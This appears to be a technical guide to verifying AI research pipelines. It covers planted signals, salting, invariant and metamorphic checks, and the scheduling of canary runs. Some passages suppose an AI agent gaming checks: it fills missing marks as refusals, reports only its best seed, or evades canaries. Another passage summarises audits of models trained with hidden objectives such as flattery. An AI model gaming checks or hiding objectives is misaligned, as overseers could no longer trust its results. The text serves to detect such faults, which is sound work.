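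The exercise exposed faults in the analysis. A burst of noise had disturbed the Louisiana detector nine seconds before the planted signal, and Hayama describes two other search programs that missed the signal because of it. One miscalculated the background noise. The other picked out the burst instead, although it showed the signal clearly once analysts pointed it to the right time. Tests on clean simulated noise would probably not have revealed either weakness. In the previous observing run, a data-quality filter had rejected one of two blind injections because of seismic noise, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010). The analysts thought they would probably have followed up the candidate anyway and ruled out the seismic activity as its cause.

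In *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, Weinstein (2017) argues that the mere possibility of a planted signal reduced bias, because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt what they already believed. The false alarm rate could not have shown whether the Big Dog was planted, because it only estimated how often noise would imitate a signal, and the Big Dog was a planted signal rather than noise.

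Recovering one planted effect is also weak evidence of how often the pipeline would find others like it. A laboratory needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its pipeline finds at least 95% of planted effects of a given size. A series that long was not feasible for a test that occupied hundreds of scientists for six months, but it is feasible for an automated pipeline that takes a few hours per run.

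### Salting a dark-matter search

Dark-matter physicists plant many small fake signals in their data at once, a practice they call salting. Analysts know that some events are fake, but they learn which ones, and how many, only after they have fixed every detail of the analysis. Salting mainly protects against bias in choosing cuts, which are rules for discarding noise. Someone who can see the true result may unconsciously choose cuts that make a signal appear or disappear.

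*Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (Agnese, Aralis et al., 2018) describes the method step by step. CDMSlite was a germanium detector in an underground laboratory in Minnesota, and the data came from February to May 2015. The team replaced a random number of recorded events, between 280 and 840, with artificial ones, called salt. They chose this range so that the salt left after the cuts would be one to three times the upper limit they expected to set on a real signal.

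The energies of the artificial events roughly followed the pattern dark matter would produce, with two parameters drawn at random and hidden from the analysts. The team made each event by scaling a standard pulse shape to match a calibration event and adding it to a sample of the detector's real noise. An experienced colleague compared the artificial events with the real ones and sent them back if something looked wrong. That colleague took no further part in the analysis.

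After the analysts had fixed their cuts, they learned that the true number of fakes was 393 and that 105 of them had survived the cuts, alongside 401 real events. The team removed the salt, put the original events back and ran the final fit, which found no evidence of dark matter. Replacing real events, rather than only adding fakes, gave the analysts less reason to tune the cuts to the particular events in front of them, because they knew that some real events they had never seen would return at the end.

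The cuts deliberately discard many events, including those near the edge of the detector, so a survival rate of 27% is not a sign of a fault. The rate can be used to test the cuts if someone predicts it first. If simulations predicted that 27% of the salt would survive and only 10% did, one of the cuts would probably be removing real signals too.

LUX, a dark matter search that used liquid xenon, planted about 100 fake events, known as salt, in its data. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains that the team built them by joining real pulses from a reserved set of calibration data to imitate collisions with atomic nuclei. One person guarded the list of fakes. According to *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021), the main drawback of salting is the difficulty of making believable fakes, and using real pulses helps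 with this. However, LUX inserted the salt when the software created the event files, so the salt could not test the detector or any earlier processing.

An AI laboratory could salt an evaluation in a similar way. A program would replace a secret number of the 1,000 answers, say between 30 and 90, with answers that people have already graded. It would restore the originals before calculating the final rate.

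### Keeping a record of every plant

If nobody removes a planted effect from the data, somebody may later report it as a discovery. LIGO's *DARM recon* gives this as the reason for keeping a careful public record of ordinary injections. For the 2009–2010 run, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists each simulated merger's time, masses, distance, and expected and recovered signal strengths. It also lists six time windows for blind injections and tests of them, including the Big Dog injection.

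Even so, one planted signal was missing from the records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with modern software. They left out the times of all known injections and checked LIGO's internal records for unlisted ones. Their strongest remaining candidate looked like a merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such an event about once in a billion years.

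A burst of noise at almost exactly the moment of the merger made them suspicious. They obtained unpublished recordings of the signals that drove the detector's mirrors and found the false merger in them. Someone had planted it without listing it. Only one detector was running at the time, and the search methods of the day needed two, so no analyst could have found the signal then. The unlisted signal became a problem nearly two decades later, when better software could search data from a single detector. The public list now includes it.

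An AI laboratory could make the same mistake much sooner, because an agent can start using a colleague's dataset the same afternoon. The tool that inserts a plant should therefore log it automatically, with the original values, the changed values and the date of removal. In a blind test the analysing agents must not be able to read this log, but somebody should check it before the laboratory publishes a result or reuses the data. LIGO's scientists needed such a check for their first real detection, in September 2015. Weinstein recalls that they looked for an injection in the channel that would have recorded one, and announced the discovery only after finding none.

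A well-documented plant can also serve as a reference for later software. Fong and colleagues used newer software in a separate search that included the Big Dog, which had been planted at a simulated distance of 9.74 megaparsecs. The 2010 software had given it a false alarm rate of one in 7,000 years. The new software typically gave that rate to signals from about 37 megaparsecs. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the new software should find about (37/9.74)³, or 55, times as many signals at that false alarm rate. This is a rough estimate because the figure for the old software comes from a single planted signal.

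### Right answers from memory

An AI agent may give the correct answer to a known experiment because the answer was in its training data, which includes many papers, textbooks and benchmark solutions. In a single run, such an answer can look exactly like one derived from the experiment's data. Luo and colleagues avoided this by inventing a task for their tests, in which a system learns to classify strings of abstract symbols according to a hidden rule. Because the task did not exist when the models were trained, they could not have memorized the rule.

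Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how much memory contributes on real tasks. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about published datasets of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a reference statistic, a simple calculation that gives the answer the data support. They edited the data to preserve, remove or reverse the evidence, and recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that the edit had worked. They also removed metadata that might reveal an edit.

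One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. The correct answer is PECAM1.

| Version of the data | Edit in the PECAM1 question | Correct response | Claude agents, all 18 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
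| Original | None | PECAM1 | 95% accuracy |
| Null | Cells and genes reordered, identifiers changed | PECAM1 | 98% gave the same answer as before |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | The data cannot decide | 35% stated this |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 61% followed the new evidence |

The null edits changed no more answers than simply running the agents again, so the edits themselves weren't confusing them. Yet the agents reached 83% accuracy with no data. In one run without PECAM1, an agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway because it had ruled out the others. Zhang and Li therefore calculated an evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was removed, and gave the new answer when the evidence was reversed. By this measure, accuracy fell from 95% to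 41%.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, they replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Accuracy with data hardly changed, from 94% to 91%, so the agents could evidently do the analysis. With the names hidden, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

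The 41% doesn't measure the share of answers the agents worked out from the data. An agent gets credit only if it responds correctly in three separate runs, so chance variation lowers the score. Choosing the only remaining option is also sensible when a question doesn't allow "I don't know". When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit agents received for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. A biologist might distrust data that contradict a well-known fact, although most agents that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. The study is also small, because the researchers had to build and verify each edit by hand. But none of this explains why hiding the names made so much difference.

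The easiest precaution for a laboratory is to hide names the agent might recognize. An agent that compares "Method 17" with "Method 42" can't rely on having read that one of them usually performs better. The laboratory can also plant effects that contradict expectations, such as a trusted safety method that makes the model worse.

When a planted effect reverses the pattern in the data, the answer key has to be updated to match. The original key from the benchmark that supplied the questions gave no credit to agents that followed the reversed data, and language models that graded the runs against that key made the same mistake. Zhang and Li compared pairs of runs on reversed data, in which one run followed the evidence and the other did not. The judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 chose the run that followed the evidence only about 12% of the time. Instructing the judge to check whether the agent's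 own analysis supported its answer raised this to 83%.

Even before the researchers edited anything, the reference statistic led them to drop four of the 22 questions they first considered, because it either contradicted the official answer or could not support it.

Planted changes can also show whether an agent's answer responds correctly to the data, even when the answer itself is wrong. In one synthetic genetics problem, the true difference between patients and healthy controls was 2.40. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87, too far off to pass. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the estimate became −1.87. The agent's estimate had changed correctly with the groups, so its error came from elsewhere in the analysis.

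### Behaviours planted in models

AI safety researchers are often looking for a behaviour of a model, and they can plant one by training. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Like LIGO's exercise, this one tested people and methods together on a single planted effect.

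*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its planted behaviour. With this many models, researchers can estimate how often an auditing method succeeds and compare methods.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Auditors found it more easily in models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on examples of it. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than one planted in either way. A laboratory testing an auditing method this way should plant the same behaviour in several ways and report the success rate for each, because an average would depend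 on how many models of each kind it trained.

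## Checking invariants on every run

Canary experiments and planted effects use inputs that somebody prepared or altered, so they miss any fault that is triggered only in real work. An invariant needs neither a prepared input nor a known answer, so a laboratory can check it on the real experiment. This check can catch even a rarely triggered fault, as long as the fault breaks the invariant when it occurs.

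### Totals that must balance

The number of items that enter a scoring step must equal the number it scores plus the number it drops. The harness breaks this rule under Method A, because 120 of the 1,000 answers are missing and it has no record of dropping them. If an engineer makes the harness log its drops, the total balances (880 + 120 = 1,000), but the reported failure rate is still 9.1%. The laboratory therefore also needs a limit on the number of drops, and it should compare that number across methods. Losing 120 answers for Method A and none for Method B biases the comparison between the methods even if both numbers are under the limit.

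In physical simulations, the totals are quantities such as mass and energy. *Large-eddy simulations with ClimateMachine* (2021) calculates the relative change in mass since the start of a simulation as ΔM(t) = (M(t) − M(0))/M(0), where M(t) is the total mass at time t, and treats energy the same way. In a one-hour simulation of a rising bubble of moist air, the losses stayed around 10⁻¹⁵, the size of rounding error. A loss of one part in a million would hardly affect a weather forecast, but here it would clearly indicate a fault, because it is a billion times larger than rounding error.

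The tester has to choose a quantity that really is conserved. Evaporation adds water to the atmosphere and rain removes it, so the atmosphere's total mass changes while the mass of dry air stays the same. A model that holds the total fixed has to lose dry air whenever water evaporates. As *The Alpha–Omega Problem in the Assessments of Atmospheric Power* (2026) points out, such a model can satisfy its own conservation equation and still be physically wrong. The change in atmospheric water should instead equal evaporation minus precipitation. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) calculates how far a forecast departs from this water budget, and from similar relations for dry air and energy. Such checks are especially useful for AI weather models, which learn from past weather and may not conserve any of these quantities. *PhysMetrics.Weather*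 (2026) uses the checks to test whether these models have learned the conservation laws from their data.

Some programs force a total to balance. The atmosphere model in *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024) regularly applies a correction that returns the mass of dry air to its initial value. A check made just after the correction would always pass, so the tester should look at the size of the correction instead. Similarly, an AI agent whose task is to make the harness's count check pass might fill in the 120 missing marks as refusals. The harness would then report 80 failures in 1,000, or 8.0%, which is further from the true 20.0% than before.

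A later step can also make a correct total wrong. *The Alpha–Omega Problem* cites work from 1991 in which post-processing of weather data substantially disrupted the mass balance. A laboratory should therefore check its totals wherever one step passes data to the next, and again on the file the agent uses to write its report.

### Symmetries and limiting cases

A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the result the same. For example, reordering the test items must not change the accuracy. A harness that skips an incomplete last batch would fail this check, because it would lose different items after the reordering. Renaming the classes in both the answers and the answer key must not change the accuracy either. Both checks are exact if the laboratory runs the scoring code on stored answers. They may not be exact if it queries the model again, because a language model may be biased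 toward whichever option comes first. A changed score would then reflect that bias rather than a fault in the harness.

Limiting cases are extreme settings for which theory predicts the result. If a tester randomly shuffles the correct labels before the pipeline reads the data, no method can predict them, so accuracy must fall to chance. (The negative control in the previous section shuffled the names of the methods instead.) With four equally common classes and 1,000 test items, a sound pipeline will almost always score between 21% and 29%. A score of 60% would mean that the labels reach the model by some other route, perhaps because the loader left them in a column of the input. Chance accuracy can be higher when some classes are more common than others. If 90% of items belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores 90%.

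The loss at the start of training is another limiting case. A newly initialised language model gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens its first loss should be near ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The earlier test with padded text applied the same formula to a specially prepared model, but the laboratory can make this check at the first step of every real run that trains a model from scratch. A much lower value suggests that the model's input includes the token it is supposed to predict, or that the code counts padding as a loss of zero. A much higher value suggests badly scaled initial weights.

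The same figure serves as a rough upper limit for models that have already been trained. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system Amazon uses to check its training software, reports a case in which the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b transposed some of the model's weight matrices. The first loss was 17.08 when it should have been 1.48. A model that guessed uniformly would need a vocabulary of 26 million tokens to do that badly. But the loss fell as training continued, so someone who checked only the direction of the curve would have missed the error.

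### Sanity checks for training code

Training code can contain serious errors and still produce a model that works fairly well. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a program that mirrors some of its training images but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored images and adjust its predictions, so the only symptom is a slightly worse score.

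Karpathy recommends several quick tests in addition to checking the initial loss. One is to train on a single batch of as few as two examples. A model with enough capacity should bring the loss down to its minimum, usually zero, and if it can't, there is a bug. Another is to replace all inputs with zeros, which should make the results worse. If it doesn't, the model is not using its inputs.

A third check finds code that accidentally mixes information between examples in a batch. The tester replaces the loss with the sum of the model's outputs for one example and calculates the gradient with respect to every input. Only that example's input should have a nonzero gradient. Software can now run these checks. *torchtest2* (2026) offers a set of sanity checks in a single call, and the blog post *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026) suggests having a coding agent run the single-batch check before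 starting a full run.

Other rules have to hold throughout training. In 2022 Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The software split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small ones, and these copies had to stay identical. A bug limited the size of the gradient for these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy still looked normal. The team found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to repair the weights.

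Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced this bug on a small scale to test TrainCheck, a program that checks rules of this kind during training. TrainCheck reported unequal copies in the third training step, one step after the bug first had an effect. It could detect the bug this quickly because the rule requires exact equality, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ in a single value breaks it.

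TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs that work correctly. It proposes a relation, such as two sets of weights being equal, and records where the relation holds and where it fails. It then looks for a condition that distinguishes the cases where it holds from those where it fails, and discards the relation if it finds none. In the traces for BLOOM, weights on different GPUs were equal in only one case for every 38 in which they differed, because most layers were split. TrainCheck still kept this relation, with the condition that the layer must not be split, whereas a tool that kept only relations that usually hold would have discarded it.

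TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 real silent errors that the researchers reproduced, each within one training step of its trigger. Methods that look for unusual values of the loss, accuracy or gradient size caught two. In one of the 18, an image processor returned only the first item of each batch, and TrainCheck detected the error because the input and output had different sizes. The two errors it missed were a miscalculated number of steps, which ended a run early, and an error confined to the code that saves the model. The 20 errors are not a random sample, so the 90% success rate may not hold for other faults. However, TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown errors.

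Wen and colleagues checked five recent models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared individual parts of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Amazon's system also runs whole training jobs to see whether they follow their settings and stay stable to the end, but only one of the 32 first showed up in these runs.

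### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to verify. For example, it is hard to prove that a route through a large road network is the shortest. But if every road runs in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a program that gives two different distances is wrong. This rule is a metamorphic relation, meaning that it states how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Symmetries are metamorphic relations in which the output stays the same.

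One of their examples is a program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It starts in the middle and then searches the half that could contain the number. A bug makes it skip one entry whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. The tester then uses this answer to create two new tests. If 25 is in sixth place, the program should find its neighbours, 18 and 40, in fifth and seventh place. Instead, it reports that neither is in the list.

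Chen and colleagues intended the method for software in daily use as well as software in development, because users seldom verify routine outputs. If the relation is broken, at least one of the outputs is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. The outputs may all be wrong even when the relation holds. For some calculations, a randomised check can limit the probability of missing an error.

Testers have applied metamorphic testing to numerical simulation, machine learning, compilers and bioinformatics, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*. The method suits scientific software because physics supplies many relations to test. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes using the symmetries of the ocean system to test ocean models, which often rely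 on old code without systematic tests. Hiremath (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, used machine learning to search for such relations and applied the search to two implementations of the same ocean application.

Interrupting an AI training run and resuming it from a saved copy should not change anything. Wen and colleagues tested this invariant by comparing the full training state just before and just after the interruption. They found five silent faults. In one, the optimizer, which updates the weights, lost its step count. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

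The usual relation for language models is that a paraphrased question should get the same answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a project that collected 191 relations from 1,024 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, all now well out of date. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), such tests found 11% of failures that traditional testing had missed, and needed no labelled data. False alarms were unavoidable. For example, an automatic paraphrase may change the meaning of a question, in which case the answer should change too.

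*From Untestable to Testable* points out that a broken relation may also come from the model's weights, where it can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Detecting the break is still useful in a research pipeline. If a grading model changes its marks when someone rewords an answer, the reported failure rate depends partly on the wording, whatever the cause.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that testers now apply metamorphic testing to autonomous agents, among other systems. Zhang and Li ran a metamorphic test when they swapped patients and healthy controls, and the agent passed it although both of its estimates were wrong.

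### Writing invariants for a new pipeline

The easiest place to start is where one step passes data to another. The engineer writes down what the first step sends, what the second must receive, which changes to the input should not affect the output, and which extreme settings have a predictable result. For the safety-training pipeline, the engineer might write the following list.

| Step | Relation | Tolerance | Fault it would reveal |
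|---|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Examples read = examples used + examples discarded | Exact | Lost or repeated examples |
| Training library | A learning rate of zero leaves every weight unchanged | Exact | Damage in loading or saving the model |
| Training library | A run resumes in the state in which it stopped | Exact | Lost settings or counters |
| Harness | Answers received = answers marked + answers dropped | Exact, with a limit on drops | Long answers that time out |
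| Grader | Adding harmless text to an answer doesn't change its mark | A few changes, if the grader is a language model | Marks that depend on length |
| Comparison script | Swapping the methods' names reverses the sign of the difference | Exact | A fixed preference for one method |

Further relations can come from past faults. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) starts from a catalogue of common mistakes in training code and works out which property each mistake would violate. A laboratory can do the same with its own list of bugs. It can also infer relations from working programs, as TrainCheck does, or ask a language model to suggest some from the documentation. These methods produce more relations than a laboratory would want to run. TrainCheck inferred about 3,000 from six example programs. The researchers cut these to 100, favouring those about code that is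 less tested or more likely to change.

The engineer should record the conditions under which each relation holds. Otherwise, as *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) explains, it is unclear whether a failure means that the program is faulty, the relation does not apply to this case, the changed input is physically impossible, or the tolerance is too tight. For example, reordering the test items must leave the accuracy unchanged, but reordering the training examples usually produces a slightly different model.

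Planting faults is a good way to test the checks themselves. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark for models of water on land, includes reference models with known defects and requires each one to fail the check meant to catch it. One defective model loses 15% of the net radiation it receives. Another has an energy error of +20 watts per square metre from 6 am to 6 pm and −20 at night. These errors cancel over a full day, so a check on the daily total would pass. The benchmark therefore checks each part of the day separately.

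Planted faults also show which relations add little. Li and colleagues note that relations differ in how many faults they detect and that running all of them takes too long in large simulations. If a relation catches no planted fault that faster ones miss, the laboratory can run it less often. How safe this is depends on which faults were planted, because the relation might be the only one that catches a kind nobody planted.

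### Setting the tolerance

Checks on counts, copies and swapped names need no tolerance, but checks on decimal calculations need some to allow for rounding, and the amount is best set by measurement. Wen and colleagues compare the gradient g from one training step with the gradient g_ref from a separate implementation, using the relative error s = ‖g − g_ref‖/‖g_ref‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They measure noise in two ways, as the difference between two identical runs and as the difference between low and high numerical precision. A part of the model fails if s is more than four times the larger of these.

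Across three models and three frameworks, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise when a known defect made the check fail. The limit of four separates the two groups only narrowly, and the noise of a new model might exceed it. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, the system plants that fault in a copy of the data and accepts the check only if the check catches the fault. If a check cannot finish, the system records the result as inconclusive rather than a pass.

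Checks on runs that depend on chance need statistical limits. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review, describes statistical metamorphic testing, which adapts the method to programs whose output varies from run to run. Suppose a change should not affect a model's accuracy, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13 points, so a limit of three standard deviations allows a gap of up to 3.4 points. If accuracy is averaged over 16 runs on each side, the limit falls to 0.85 points.

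Sometimes an exact balance is impossible. The climate model in *ClimSim-Online* (2023) replaces part of the physics with a neural network that also predicts the water leaving the air, so the researchers could not enforce the water budget exactly and required only a small relative error, for example below 5%. That tolerance would be far too loose for the harness, because 50 of 1,000 answers could go missing without failing the check. If all 50 were harmful, a true failure rate of 20.0% would be reported as 150 in 950, or 15.8%.

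### Errors that preserve every relation

A grader that marks long harmful answers as refusals passes the count check and, under Method A, lowers the reported failure rate to 8.0%. An engineer can expose this fault by adding a few harmless, irrelevant paragraphs to each of the 80 short harmful answers that the grader marks correctly, then grading them again. The marks should not change, but this grader now marks the answers as refusals.

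This relation works because someone thought to test length. A grader that marked every harmful answer about chemistry as a refusal, whatever its length, would pass the count, length and reordering checks. Similarly, shape checks missed gpt-oss-20b's transposed matrices because the matrices were square and kept the same shape when transposed. *HydroTuring* includes a model in which the groundwater budget closes even though one component has the wrong sign.

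Checks like these cannot catch some errors because the program does exactly what its settings specify. An agent might compare Method A with Method B but train B with a learning rate that is far too low. The comparison is unfair, but no examples go missing, the first loss is near its expected value, the copies on different GPUs match, and swapping the names reverses the difference. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude such settings, called hyperparameters, from TrainCheck's scope. If the laboratory fixes the settings in advance, it can catch unapproved changes by comparing every run with the plan, but this won't reveal a bad choice in the plan itself.

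Existing checks rarely detect unapproved changes. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) deliberately changed the random seed, a software version, the data split or the number of cross-validation folds in published machine-learning projects. The projects' own checks detected 2 of 23 changes. The sample is small, and many of the checks were never meant to protect these choices.

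Changing a seed is often harmless because one seed is usually as valid as another, but an agent can also try ten seeds and report only the best result. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, the best of ten will be about 1.2 points above the average. If the agent does this for only one of two equally good methods, that method will usually appear better, even though each run satisfies every invariant.

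## How often to check, and what to do when a check fails

Checking an invariant takes almost no compute, so it can run with every experiment. A canary experiment uses compute that could go to real work, so the laboratory must decide how many real runs to allow between canaries. This number is easy to calculate if a fault affects tests and real work alike.

### How many tests it takes to find a fault

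If a fault affects a fraction f of inputs, a test on a randomly chosen input misses it with probability 1 − f, and at least one of k such tests catches it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). If f is 1%, that comes to 298.1, so the laboratory needs 299 tests. For rare faults, the required number is approximately 3/f.

After 299 passes, the laboratory can be fairly confident that no fault affects 1% of inputs or more. But a pipeline with a fault that affects one input in a thousand would still pass all 299 tests 74% of the time.

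### How much real work a fault corrupts first

Suppose the laboratory runs one canary after every R real runs. A fault begins just after a canary and corrupts each later run, real or canary, with probability f. On average, it takes 1/f canaries to get the first failure. By then the pipeline has completed an average of R/f real runs, and the fault has corrupted an average of f × R/f = R of them. This average doesn't depend on f, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but corrupts runs more slowly.

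The table shows this for R = 50 in a laboratory that completes 500 real runs a day.

| Share of runs affected | Average canaries until one fails | Real runs by then | Time taken | Average corrupted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50 | 2.4 hours | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 500 | 1 day | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 5,000 | 10 days | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 100 days | 50 |

A fault is more likely to begin partway between two canaries than just after one, which lowers the average number of corrupted results to R(1 − f/2). This is 25 for a fault that affects every run, but stays close to R for a rare fault. The number also varies a lot. With a rare fault, each affected run has a 1 in 51 chance of being the canary, so the fault corrupts no more than about 35 real results half the time and more than 150 one time in twenty.

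The calculation assumes that canaries meet the trigger as often as real work does and that every affected canary visibly fails. If canaries meet the trigger with probability g, and an affected canary fails with probability d, the average becomes R × f/(g × d), and no canary ever fails if g is zero. If canaries meet the trigger half as often as real work does, the average damage doubles to 100 results.

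The value of d is often well below one. The earlier canary with a mean score of 71.2 caught a 1.6-point shift only 16% of the time in a single run, so at R = 50 a fault of that size in every run would corrupt about 315 results before being caught. Averaging four canary runs after every 50 real runs raises d to 84% and reduces the number of corrupted results to about 59. If the same four runs were spread out, one after every 12 or 13 real runs, and judged separately, the fault would corrupt about 79 results and there would be four times as many false alarms.

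Medical laboratories measure control samples of known content alongside patients' samples, but they were slow to plan their checks this way. *Analytical Sigma metrics* reports that they set the frequency by rule of thumb, such as once a day or once a shift, until Curt Parvin published a model in 2008 that tied the frequency to the number of patients' results at risk. Few laboratories could use the model until other researchers turned its equations into charts about ten years later. In *Patient risk*, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams compare a laboratory that tests 50 patient samples between checks with one that tests 300. They call the number of samples between checks the critical design factor for limiting the harm from an undetected malfunction. All three worked for Bio-Rad, which sells control materials, but the arithmetic above supports their claim.

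### Choosing the interval

A shorter interval between checks limits the damage but uses more compute and causes more false alarms. The next table again assumes 500 real runs a day, canaries as large as real runs, and control limits that give a false alarm rate of 0.27%.

| Real runs per canary | Average corrupted results | Canaries as a share of all runs | Time between canaries | False alarms a year |
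|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 29 minutes | about 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.4 hours | about 10 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5% | 9.6 hours | 2 or 3 |

A laboratory that runs one canary for every R real runs can choose R to minimize the total resources used for canaries and repairs. Suppose a new fault begins once in every F real runs, and repairing each corrupted result takes the equivalent of C runs. For each real run, the laboratory then uses 1/R runs on canaries and the equivalent of R × C/F runs on repairs. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at R = √(F/C). With a fault every 25,000 runs and repairs equivalent to 10 runs each, the best R is 50 and the total is equivalent to 4% of the compute used for real work. Halving or doubling R raises the total only to 5%, so rough estimates of F and C are good enough. The harm from a wrong decision about a model's safety is harder to quantify,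 and a laboratory that makes such decisions should choose a smaller R.

Medical standards call for more frequent checks when a method is less reliable. *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* uses the sigma metric, which takes the largest acceptable error, subtracts the method's bias and divides the result by the method's standard deviation. A method that scores at least 6 needs two control measurements per 1,000 patient samples, while one that scores below 4 needs six per 45, about 67 times as many per sample. The consequences of an error also matter. Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, point out that misclassifying 10% of patients is worse in a test for heart attacks than in one for blood fats.

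*Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* sets targets of a detection rate above 90% and a false alarm rate below 5%. The false alarm target is too loose for a pipeline with ten canaries a day, because a 5% rate would mean about 180 false alarms a year. Each one can also lead to unnecessary work. A laboratory specialist interviewed by Paxton said that her laboratory repeats many patients' tests unnecessarily because it has set its controls to catch nearly every error. She preferred this to missing errors, but thought the design could be better.

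Critics of quality control in medical laboratories find it too expensive. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) cites an estimate that controls make up as much as 35% of all measurements, while laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs. A low rejection rate alone doesn't show that the controls are excessive, since a laboratory with few faults would reject few runs even if its controls caught every fault. But if controls made up 35% of measurements, it would be reasonable to ask whether smaller canaries or more invariants could catch the same faults.

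A single long training run needs checks along the way for the same reason. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes training a language model, mentions a subtle bug in the code that splits each layer across several processors. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model had trained on a trillion tokens before the team saw that it was performing worse than expected. All the processors that shared a layer had started from the same random seed instead of different ones, and the team had to restart the run. Comparing the seeds before the first step would have taken less than a second.

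### Fixed and random timing

On a fixed schedule with one canary after every R real runs, a fault that affects every run can corrupt at most R real results before a canary fails. With R = 50, it corrupts 25 on average. If the scheduler instead makes each run a canary with probability 1 in 51, the fault corrupts 50 on average, and one in twenty gaps between canaries is longer than 150 real runs.

A fixed schedule can miss a fault that also follows a schedule. If the grader exceeds its time limit only when the cluster is busy, and the canary always runs at 3 am, the canary will pass every night while the harness loses answers every afternoon. A good compromise is to divide the work into blocks of 50 real runs and put one canary at a random place in each block. The gap between canaries then stays below about 100 real runs, and a fault that affects every run corrupts about 29 results on average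 before a canary catches it. Random timing also makes the canary harder to predict for an agent trying to evade it, although the agent may still recognise the test from its content.

No schedule reliably catches a fault that disappears before the next check. With one canary per 50 real runs (R = 50), a fault that lasts for ten real runs has about a one in five chance of overlapping with a canary. Gruber and colleagues describe the same weakness in medical laboratories, where a clot in a pipette may spoil a few samples and be gone by the next control. For such faults, the laboratory depends on invariant checks.

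### Checks before and after publication

A laboratory can also hold each result until the next canary passes. Medical laboratories call this bracketed quality control, and *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes it as a method for analysers that run without interruption. Holding results uses no extra compute but delays every result. With a canary every 50 runs (R = 50) and 500 runs a day, the average wait is 1.2 hours plus the time the canary takes, or 4.2 hours if the canary trains a model for three hours.

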